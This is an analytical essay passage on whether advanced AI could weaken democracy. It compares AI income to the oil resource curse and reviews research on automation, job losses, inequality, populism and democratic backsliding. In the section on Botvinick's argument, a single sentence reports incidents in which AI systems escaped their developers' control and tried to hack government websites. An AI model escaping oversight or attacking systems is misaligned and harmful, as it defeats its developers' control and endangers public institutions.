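Scholars disagree about how much taxation matters. Ross cites John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, a later review by Ross (2015), describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more, while a "windfall" treatment did not. This supports the idea that taxpayers are more watchful, though monitoring officials falls far short of forcing a ruler to hold elections.

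### The "intelligence curse"

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments look after citizens largely because they need citizens' taxes and could lose power without citizens' support. They argue that companies, similarly, offer engineers free meals and laundry because they need the engineers' skills.

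In their view, AGI would break this link because it would be more like oil than like the plough or the steam engine. It takes immense capital to develop, and it would be controlled by a few AI companies, their home governments, and the makers of chips, robots and electricity. Income from it would not depend on a large workforce. Spending on schools and welfare would then bring no return, and a government that taxed AI to support its people might fall behind governments that did not.

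Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Unlike AI, oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop businesses that need capable workers. Oil states also need people to run their ministries and armies, but Drago and Laine think AI and robots will eventually do that work too.

They think a country can escape this outcome if its institutions are strong enough to share the income, or if people's work stays valuable in its economy. To keep work valuable, they favour AI that assists people over AI that replaces them.

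Drago and Laine make one claim about living standards and another about political power, and the two need separate evidence. They quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers spent more on their people because they faced credible threats of revolt. A government with AI income could likewise keep its citizens healthy and comfortable without giving them any say in how they are governed.

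### Does oil prevent democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 10 based on Polity's data, with its fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, earlier levels of democracy and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. He found no such effect for exports of food and other farm goods. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them rather than to the state.

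The estimated harm to democracy was much smaller in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

He also found some support for the tax explanation. Governments that relied more on taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Either oil affects democracy mostly through other channels or the tax data measured the mechanism poorly. The effect of taxes faded within two or three years.

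Oil countries may differ from other countries in ways these controls missed, such as their colonial history. Researchers can remove differences that stay constant by using fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. When Ross did this, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on changes within countries. Using data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher, while 19 tended to be more democratic and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

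Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed their data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of developing countries' oil income. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. According to one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

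Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo's country histories have no control group. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but this does not rule out a curse, because other countries moved much further towards democracy in the same years and oil producers might have done so too without their oil.

When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil on democracy to change in the early 1980s, they found that it was negative afterwards, even with fixed effects. The size of the effect is uncertain. In one version of their analysis, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect is assumed to change in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to change in 1984. Andersen and Ross think the effect changed because governments captured oil income, but say they can't prove it.

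Part of the remaining disagreement may come from confusing high oil income with rising oil income. In his 2015 review, Ross notes that several studies finding no resource curse test whether a change in oil income leads to a change in democracy. Short-term rises seem to have no consistent effect, while years of high income help dictatorships survive. This is plausible, because rulers need time to build patronage networks and savings. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy.

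Other researchers are not convinced that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on Polity scores, civil liberties or political rights. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa created what looks like a worldwide pattern. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, write that the field is perhaps further from consensus than it was a decade or more earlier.

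The best-supported claim is that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil income have been less likely to become democracies. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that a new source of income would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

### Do earlier institutions make the difference?

Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials, working courts and an active press before it found oil. It saved much of its oil income in a national fund, which Drago and Laine valued at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Ross found that large oil discoveries did no discernible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

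Kuwait had no comparable institutions when it began earning oil income. Its ruling family had relied on merchants for money, which gave the merchants some influence. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Kuwait later established an elected parliament, but the emir suspended it in 2024.

These histories fit the idea that earlier institutions protect a country, but they are weak evidence on their own. Norway was already richer and better educated, and it depended much less on oil. In 1995, fuel exports were worth about 13% of Norway's economy and 46% of Kuwait's. A reader on the discussion forum LessWrong made a similar objection to the comparison of Norway with Congo in *The Intelligence Curse*, saying that the two countries differ in too many other ways.

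Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tried to make fairer comparisons. They compared each of 12 oil countries with a composite of several countries without large discoveries, built to match the oil country's earlier history as closely as possible. After the oil countries' discoveries peaked, their level of democracy ended up on average 8% below that of their composites. Countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, showed no significant change.

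Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that strong democracies can escape the curse. However, it is an imperfect guide to AI. The peak is when new discoveries start to decline, and Masi and Ricciuti suggest that leaders then restrict access to what remains. AI income might keep growing, in which case leaders would not have that motive.

Some studies of other democracies in Ross's 2015 review found that oil makes them more stable, while others found no such effect. A few found that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions survive but endangers poorer ones. Findings on local governments are more consistent. In seven studies covering places such as Brazil, India and the United States, windfalls from oil or the central government tended to keep elected local officials in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% rise in transfers from the central government was associated with an increase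 of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found. Another Brazilian study found that oil money helped incumbents for only one election cycle.

This suggests that an established democracy is more likely to drift toward authoritarian rule than to break down suddenly. An incumbent with a large new income could cut taxes, spend more and win re-election without interfering with the vote. Norway's experience is reassuring about that situation, but much less so about full automation, because about 30% of its state revenue comes from oil and the rest still depends largely on people who work.

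### Where AI income may differ from oil income

Ross gives the economist Hazem Beblawi's widely accepted definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly, and only a few people help to produce them. Full automation would meet the last condition, but the other two are harder to meet.

#### Who receives the money

Private companies currently receive most of the income from AI, and governments take a share through taxes, such as the 21% US federal tax on company profits. Governments of oil states took about half of oil profits in the early 1960s, when Andersen and Ross find no sign of a resource curse. On that evidence, a government would have to tax AI far more heavily than it taxes companies now, or take ownership of it, before it resembled Kuwait. A study of five oil-rich former Soviet states, described in Ross's 2015 review, also found that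 oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

But the oil companies of the 1960s were mostly foreign, whereas the owners of AI companies may be citizens of the democracies they want to influence. Preventing the government from receiving the income could therefore leave it with people who can spend it on politics.

Drago and Laine's argument is also in some tension with their claim that competition between countries will discourage governments from taxing AI to pay for a basic income. The same competition should make it harder for governments to live on AI income, because a company can build its next data centre in a country with lower taxes, while an oil field cannot move. A government in this position would have to keep taxing its people or spend less. It might neglect them because it was poor, whereas a rentier state can neglect its people because it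 does not need their taxes.

#### Customers and competition

Kuwait's oil income doesn't depend on whether Kuwaitis can afford oil, because foreigners buy most of it. But an AI company that sells mainly at home would lose customers if its products put enough people out of work. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich owners could trade goods such as computing power, land and energy among themselves, with ordinary consumers mattering less and less. This is possible under full automation, but until then, companies that sell to households have a reason to want them to have money. A small country that sells computing to the rest of the world would be much more like an oil exporter.

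AI may also produce less rent than Drago and Laine expect. If several companies sell similar systems, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running them. Customers would then keep much of the benefit, and governments would have less profit to tax. The owners of scarce chips or electricity could still earn large rents, even if AI companies did not.

#### Chips, power and trade

An oil field can produce for decades, but a data centre needs constant electricity and new chips every few years, and few countries can make the most advanced chips themselves. Foreign governments, chip makers and power companies could therefore interrupt a government's AI income, which makes the government less secure than it might appear from its revenue. This gives leverage to the suppliers, and ordinary citizens would benefit only if they worked for those suppliers or if the suppliers took their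 side.

#### Income that makes the rich less afraid of democracy

Government income from AI might even help democracy in some countries. Ross's 2015 review describes Thad Dunning's argument that oil can encourage democracy where inequality is high, because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich. Dunning thinks this happened in Latin America. AI could have the same effect if the public owned a large part of it. If the rich owned most of it, taxing AI would mean taxing them, and the benefit would disappear.

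#### How stable the scenario is

The LessWrong reader also doubted that the intelligence curse would have time to develop. He thought the scenario assumed that AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous in other ways, and that a few owners would then hold roughly equal systems. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that stretches over decades, but it matters less for the argument about incentives, because governments could start to rely less on workers well before full automation.

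### Labour's share of tax revenue

Governments of rich countries are still far from relying on AI income for their revenue. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions each provide roughly a quarter of tax revenue. Most of that money comes from wages, although income tax also covers dividends and other income from capital. Consumption taxes provide most of the rest, and people pay much of that from their wages too. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

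Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of state revenue that comes from resources, which is about 30% in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They argue that if rich countries' revenue starts to look more like that of these states, the intelligence curse is taking hold.

The share of government revenue that comes from taxing workers is a useful measure of how much a government depends on them, but a fall in that share would not be enough to show that democracy was in danger. Norway gets much of its revenue from oil, and Ireland gets more than a fifth of its tax revenue from companies, much of it from a few American multinationals, yet both are democracies. The share can also fall because booming profits bring in more tax. If taxes on wages still raise as much money as before, the government still needs workers to pay for its existing services.

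It would be more worrying if revenue from taxing wages also fell, after inflation, and revenue from AI replaced it. If wages fell before governments found a way to tax AI, governments would face a budget crisis. They might then have to ask citizens for other taxes, which would temporarily give those citizens more bargaining power.

Under partial automation, labour's share of revenue might hardly change even if most people no longer paid much income tax, because a few highly paid specialists could make up the difference. The number of people who provide most of the income tax would then be a better guide to how many citizens the government depends on.

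The research on oil states doesn't show how far the share of revenue from taxing workers would have to fall to have a similar effect. Ross's measure of taxation combined taxes on people with taxes on company profits, so a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have counted as relying on taxes. If Drago and Laine are right, spending on schools should fall along with revenue from taxes on wages, even in countries with plenty of money. If governments keep funding schools that no longer raise their revenue, as Oman's rulers did with public services, they must have a motive other than revenue.

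## Job loss, inequality and support for authoritarian leaders

Governments would stop depending on workers only after machines had taken over much of the economy. Voters could react to AI much sooner, while they still have full political power, and might elect leaders who then dismantle democracy.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe how AI could harm democracy if its gains go to a few people and human work loses value. Greater inequality gives rich people more influence over policy, encourages corruption, and increases public discontent, which helps populists. A weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality through taxes and spending, so each problem makes the other worse. Bell and Korinek think that large-scale job losses could speed up this cycle until society settles into a state with far greater income inequality and less political influence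 for ordinary citizens. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a more extreme "tail risk", in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

The influence of the rich could grow even if voters stayed perfectly calm. The route through angry voters is longer, and people often treat evidence for one of its steps as evidence for all of them:

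1. AI takes away many people's jobs, pay or prospects.
2. These people become angry and lose trust in politicians or in democracy.
3. Their anger changes enough votes to put a leader with authoritarian aims in power.
4. That leader weakens courts, legislatures and elections.

If each of the four steps had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 13%. The 60% is invented, and even if it were right, the risk could be higher than 13%, because some steps can happen without the ones before them.

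### Anger that comes before job losses

Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and the AI company Anthropic who was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone else. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (Botvinick, 2026), published in December, he calls for federal legislation and welcomes Americans' new interest in AI safety, which followed incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and tried to hack government websites. But he thinks much of the debate has turned into indignation at symbols such as data centres and at the heads of AI companies. In his account, the main theme of the 2026 midterm campaign was that a few corrupt oligarchs had captured the government and were imposing their will on "real Americans". Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, from opposite ends of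 American politics, both voiced versions of it at a meeting in Washington that September.

AI can affect politics even if nobody loses a job to it. According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*, AI was gaining importance for US voters faster than any other issue in 2026, and most people who argue about it will care less about AI itself than about how it affects their existing beliefs and political agendas.

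Botvinick's argument requires a reason for a leader elected by people who are angry at AI to want to use more of it. One possible reason is that such a leader could punish the AI companies by taking control of them. Voters would see the oligarchs lose power, and the government would gain their data centres. But if elections stayed free, voters who dislike AI could turn against a leader who expanded its use. Sanders and Bannon also agree far more on whom to blame than on how to govern, and the party that gained in the midterms was an established opposition party.

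### Has AI cost people their jobs?

The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is making it harder for some young people to start a career but has not put large numbers of people out of work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. The November 2025 version of the paper put this gap at 16%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and dismissals increased little. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does people's tasks for them, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people with their tasks.

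The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and adjust for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they adjust for education. Some of it appeared before generative AI existed. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

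Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people in France had also fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique, in *IA générative*, put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms. Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

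In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same problem in US unemployment figures for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate excludes people who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

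These results can all be true. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or stay at university for another year. Employment in programming then falls, but unemployment doesn't rise. If this is happening, the main loss so far is in the quality of first jobs, and much of the resulting disappointment won't show up in unemployment figures.

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 3% of them, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. The question about job loss leaves out anyone who was never hired. These people rarely know whether AI was the reason, so they may be slower to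 assign blame than workers whose factory has closed.

None of this shows what will happen by 2035, because AI systems are improving quickly and firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. But mass job losses had not happened as of 2026, so a political reaction that year could not have been a response to actual losses on that scale.

### How automation and trade have changed votes

Industrial robots are the closest precedent that researchers have studied in detail. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) examined voters in western Europe. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in an earlier labour market, based on age, sex, education and region. They then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was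 installing robots. They did not rely on people's current jobs, because a car worker who had lost his job to a robot and now drove a van would look safe from automation.

People who were more vulnerable on this measure were more likely to support the radical right. They were also more likely to support the radical left, but by a significantly smaller amount. The researchers used robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption at home, which reduced the chance that something else in a country had caused both the robot adoption and the votes.

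*We Were the Robots* (2019), an earlier version of this research, also examined the attitudes of people vulnerable to automation. They felt worse off, were less satisfied with the government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. This is some of the best evidence that economic losses from technology create political grievances, but people can be dissatisfied with how their democracy works without wanting to replace it.

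Competition from imports has had similar effects. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) compared American areas whose industries faced more or less competition from China. The areas hit harder moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. In congressional elections, hard-hit areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where most people belonged to minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

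In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if imports from China had grown half as fast. In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) estimated that she would have won the same three states if robots had stopped spreading. But Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved 1% of the vote could be said to have decided the election. These estimates show that a modest economic effect can change who governs, but not that trade or robots explain most of Trump's support.

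Votes for the radical right are also an imperfect measure of support for authoritarian rule. Some radical-right parties have joined governments and left office after losing an election.

#### Survey experiments about AI

In an experiment in Britain and the United States, a team from the University of Vienna and LMU Munich led some people to expect that AI would mostly replace human work and others to expect that it would mostly create new work. Those who expected replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. This shows that the prospect of job losses can affect political attitudes before any jobs are lost. However, the gap between the groups could come partly from the prospect of new work raising trust, and attitudes reported minutes after reading about AI may not last until an election.

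*No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019) found less reason to expect political change. In three experiments, Zhang told American workers about automation's past and future effects on jobs. This convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

Zhang suggests that workers who lose out to machines may blame immigrants or foreign competition. This would explain how robots could increase support for parties that say little about robots. Regulating AI might also fail to reduce the anger, because the angriest voters might want something else.

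### Do unequal democracies backslide more often?

In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 92 countries between 1995 and 2020. They used V-Dem's expert ratings to identify erosion, their term for backsliding led by an elected government. To count, a country needed significant declines both in checks by courts or the legislature and in accountability to voters and civil society. The declines also had to result from the government's attempt to gain power. They found 23 episodes in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

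They measured inequality in income after taxes and benefits, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. In 2017 Sweden's Gini was 26.4 and that of the United States was 38.4. Their simplest model gives a country as equal as Sweden a 4% chance of erosion in a given year, compared with 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States. It gives South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, a 31% chance.

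These are the chances that a country is in an episode, which may have begun years earlier. The chance that a new episode begins is much lower, at roughly 1.2% a year (23 episodes in about 1,900 country-years). Of the countries that had episodes, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by the end of the period, on the classification of regimes that Rau and Stokes use. They excluded democracies that fell to coups, so their results are weak evidence about that danger.

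Their model gives a rough idea of how much AI might matter. If AI raised the Gini coefficient of a country like the United States by five points, the predicted chance of democratic erosion would rise from 8.4% to between 11% and 12%. This estimate assumes that inequality causes erosion and that inequality created by AI within a few years would have the same effect as inequality that built up over generations.

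AI would not necessarily raise the Gini coefficient that much. If it mainly lowered the pay of lawyers and programmers, it could narrow the gap between them and lower-paid workers, even while the owners of AI companies became much richer. The owners' gains would still be a concern, because Rau and Stokes also found more democratic erosion where the richest 1% held a larger share of wealth. That share predicted erosion slightly better than their other measures of inequality.

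#### Does inequality cause the backsliding?

The link between inequality and democratic erosion is unusually consistent. Rau and Stokes found it in more than 100 statistical models and with four sources of Gini data. It remains when they leave out the United States, use another research team's list of backsliding countries, or compare each country only with itself over time. Ross's original finding on oil did not pass that last test.

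Rau and Stokes think their results are unlikely to be due to backsliding leaders causing inequality by rewarding their rich friends. Incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, both left-wing leaders who weakened democracy. Even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán and India's Narendra Modi favoured more generous spending than their competitors on the right.

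These examples make reverse causation less plausible, but other explanations remain. For example, the decline of trade unions could have both increased inequality and weakened the organisations that resist an ambitious president. Comparing the same country at different times does not rule this out, because unions can decline while inequality grows.

Inequality also does not explain why backsliding became so much more common during these years. In one of Rau and Stokes's models, the odds of erosion rise by about 20% a year, or about sixfold over a decade, even when inequality and national income stay the same. They suggest that leaders copied each other, as when Jair Bolsonaro's supporters in Brazil repeated much of what had happened in Washington after the 2020 election. But any change that affected many countries at once could produce this pattern, including growing pessimism among the V-Dem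 experts who rate countries. Rau and Stokes mention Little and Meng's doubts about expert ratings, but note that Little and Meng consider V-Dem's the best.

### Polarisation, culture and the choices of leaders

Polarisation predicts erosion about as well as inequality does. Suppose someone picks two country-years at random, one with erosion and one without, and asks a model which is which. Using inequality, national income and the year, Rau and Stokes's model ranks the pair correctly about 80% of the time. Using only polarisation and the year, it is right 83% of the time, and adding inequality raises this to 88%. (A model that guessed at random would be right half the time.)

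Rau and Stokes think inequality causes some of the polarisation. Leaders in unequal countries can tell people who feel left behind to blame the rich, migrants or minorities, and voters who despise the other party will forgive more from their own. If so, AI could contribute to backsliding by worsening existing polarisation, and the same job losses might do little harm to democracy in a less polarised country. Inequality still predicts democratic erosion in their model after they control for polarisation, so it probably contributes to erosion in other ways too.

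Other researchers doubt that economic losses are the main reason people vote for populists. Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, used interviews with the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. Changes in their personal finances explained little about who moved towards Trump. Worries about the position of white Americans at home, and of the United States in the world, explained more. Morgan (2018) reanalysed her data and argued that the data could not separate economic interests from status as clearly as Mutz claimed. For example, a person who fears China's rise may be worried about national prestige, their job, or both.

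Margalit (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, argues that economic shocks can decide a close election and still explain only a small share of the populist vote. This reconciles much of the evidence and fits the studies of robots and imports well. On this view, AI could tip an election towards a populist who already had a large following for other reasons, but would be unlikely to create that following by itself.

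Voters may get authoritarian rule without wanting it. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top*, Bartels (2023) found that populist attitudes among European citizens had changed little over about two decades, even as populist parties alarmed commentators. In his account, Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland won power largely as ordinary conservative oppositions to unpopular governments, and their leaders then chose to entrench themselves.

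Voters in polarised countries may also do little to stop such leaders. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions. They concluded that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically punish a candidate from their own side for holding such positions.

If Bartels is right, job losses from AI would endanger democracy less by creating a new mass movement against it than by leading voters to throw out whoever was governing at the time. The main opposition might be a moderate party that extends unemployment benefits in one country and a party led by someone like Orbán in another. Similar job losses could therefore have opposite effects on democracy, so their size would be a poor guide to the result.

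It also makes the last step in the argument the hardest to forecast. Rau and Stokes can identify the kinds of country more at risk, but not which politician will lead the opposition in a given year.

### Would office workers react like factory workers?

Robots and Chinese imports mostly affected manufacturing, often in towns with few other large employers. When a factory closed, nearby shops lost customers and house prices fell, so people who had never worked there suffered too. Office workers are more likely to live in large cities with many kinds of employer. If AI reduces hiring in thousands of firms at once, the losses will be more scattered, and perhaps less likely to turn a whole district against the established parties.

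AI also seems to affect different people, possibly those whose jobs can be done from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs in France to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent American graduates in 2026 was related to whether their occupation allowed remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work did not explain the gap in their data, so the connection is uncertain.

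Graduates in most rich countries are less likely than other voters to support the radical right. Graduates who lose out to AI might turn to the radical left instead, or demand higher taxes on AI companies. Graduates also tend to vote more than other people, and many know how to organise a campaign or bring a court case, which could help those who lose out win compensation through ordinary politics.

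Educated people with poor prospects have sometimes threatened dictatorships. Campante and Chor (2012), in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, argued that schooling in many Arab countries had grown faster than opportunities for educated workers, and that this contributed to the uprisings of 2011. Frustrated graduates may therefore be as dangerous to an authoritarian government as to an elected one. The uprisings also show that a revolt against a dictator does not always produce a lasting democracy.

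Earlier office technology did more to stabilize politics than to disrupt it. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed British workers between 1997 and 2017. As industries adopted more computers and software, workers with middle and high levels of education gained economically and became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. These "ordinary winners" get little attention because they are content.

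AI could make politics less stable if it replaces experienced professionals as well as beginners, because established parties could lose voters who benefited from previous waves of technology. If it helps most educated workers and harms only some beginners, the winners may keep outnumbering the losers, as they did with earlier software. Payroll data from 2026 still look more like this milder case, since experienced workers have not fallen behind and are doing well in jobs where AI assists them.

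Voters may also blame AI more readily than they blamed robots, because AI companies and their chief executives are famous, whereas few people could have named the manufacturer of the robot that replaced them. Opposition to data centres has already reached the ballot in several American states. Anger at a few companies could lead to regulation, a fairly normal democratic response, or it could help the kind of leader Botvinick fears. Research on industrial robots cannot show which is more likely, because voters rarely blamed the robots' makers.

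### If incomes rise but many people lose status

AI could make a country richer on average while lowering many people's social status. In Rau and Stokes's model that controls for the year, a doubling of income per person would offset the added risk to democracy from a rise of about five points in the Gini index, which is less than half the gap between Sweden and the United States. In their model without the year, a doubling would offset a rise of only about 0.1 points. It is therefore unclear how much growth would compensate for greater inequality.

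Losing status can affect people's votes even if they never become poor. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain whose routine jobs were becoming rarer, including office clerks and factory workers. Support for the populist right grew among those who kept such jobs while their occupation declined. He concluded that a sense of relative decline mattered more than actual hardship.

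AI could leave millions of people feeling that their skills have lost their value, even while employment and average pay rise. An accountant who keeps her job and salary but spends her day approving a machine's work would not appear in any count of job losses. She might still feel that her training had become worthless and that her children should not follow her into the profession.

Bell and Korinek favour using AI to help workers, giving employees more say over how firms adopt it, and changing taxes that make machines cheaper to use than people. If AI still eliminates many jobs, they want other ways to distribute income, without short-sighted work requirements. Policies that keep people in useful jobs would do more to protect their status than payments would. Even if a government paid former professionals enough to keep the Gini coefficient unchanged, many of them might still vote in response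 to their loss of status.

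## How elections and institutions might absorb the shock

Voters who lose jobs or status to AI may turn to a leader who weakens democracy, but other politicians have a reason to help these voters first, to avoid losing their votes. Boix calls this "re-equilibration", and the argument that rich democracies will adapt to AI depends largely on it.

### Re-equilibration

In Boix's account, democracy lasts when no important group would gain by overturning it. AI could upset this balance by making some people much worse off. Parties would then compete for these people's votes by offering retraining, benefits or limits on the technology. Fear of defeat is enough to make politicians do this, even if they don't care about democracy. If the winning party keeps its promise and the policy works, the people AI made worse off have less reason to want a different kind of regime.

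Boix thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries if the shock is not too abrupt or too large and politicians answer to the public rather than to a few rich people or industries. He bases this partly on those countries' wealth. His *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads* puts today's incomes at 10 to 15 times their level when industrialisation began, which should soften the political effect of automation. He also cites his research with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller, which found that inequality no longer makes democracy less stable in highly developed countries.

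That finding seems to contradict Rau and Stokes, who found more democratic erosion in unequal countries even after allowing for income. The two findings may be compatible, because Rau and Stokes counted episodes of backsliding, and hardly any of their countries stopped being democracies. Wealth may do more to prevent democracy from collapsing than to protect the courts and the press. Boix himself expects worrying effects on the quality of democracy.

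Re-equilibration also protects some voters better than others. Politicians must respond to the voters who decide elections, but a party can often win without a group that is small, scattered or unlikely to turn out. Young people who cannot find a first job in their field have had the clearest losses so far, and they fit this description fairly well.

Business may also resist public spending more than it used to, because companies that employ few people gain little from public schools and health care. Boix expects such companies to oppose broad programmes, while voters with no hope of a well-paid job may give up on training and demand money instead. Past governments could often find policies that suited both sides, but this would become harder.

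### Poorer countries

Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries. Many of them grew by making goods cheaply for export, and robots could let companies move that production back to the rich countries where their customers live. A middle-income democracy might then lose factories and tax revenue at the same time. Its politicians would fear defeat as much as politicians elsewhere, but they would have less money and fewer capable officials to spend it. Boix expects democracies in this position to become more fragile, and dictatorships to become less likely to democratise. Re-equilibration can do little in a dictatorship, especially if AI leaves the ruling class unharmed.

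The forecast depends on the price of machines. If AI makes automated production cheap to set up, as happened with mobile phones, even poor countries could expand manufacturing for their own people, though the factories might employ few of them. If automated production stays expensive, Boix suggests that migration to rich countries may be the main remaining way out of poverty. He thinks migration should be gradual because it could cause a backlash. Such a backlash could strengthen the radical right in the countries he is more hopeful about.

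### Will institutions slow the shock down?

Boix's first condition is easier to meet if AI changes society slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that people and organisations will determine the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But even if AI discovered drugs much faster, for example, patients would still wait years for clinical trials. The three also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

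Narayanan and Kapoor had set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. If AI follows the same pattern, several elections will take place while most voters still have jobs.

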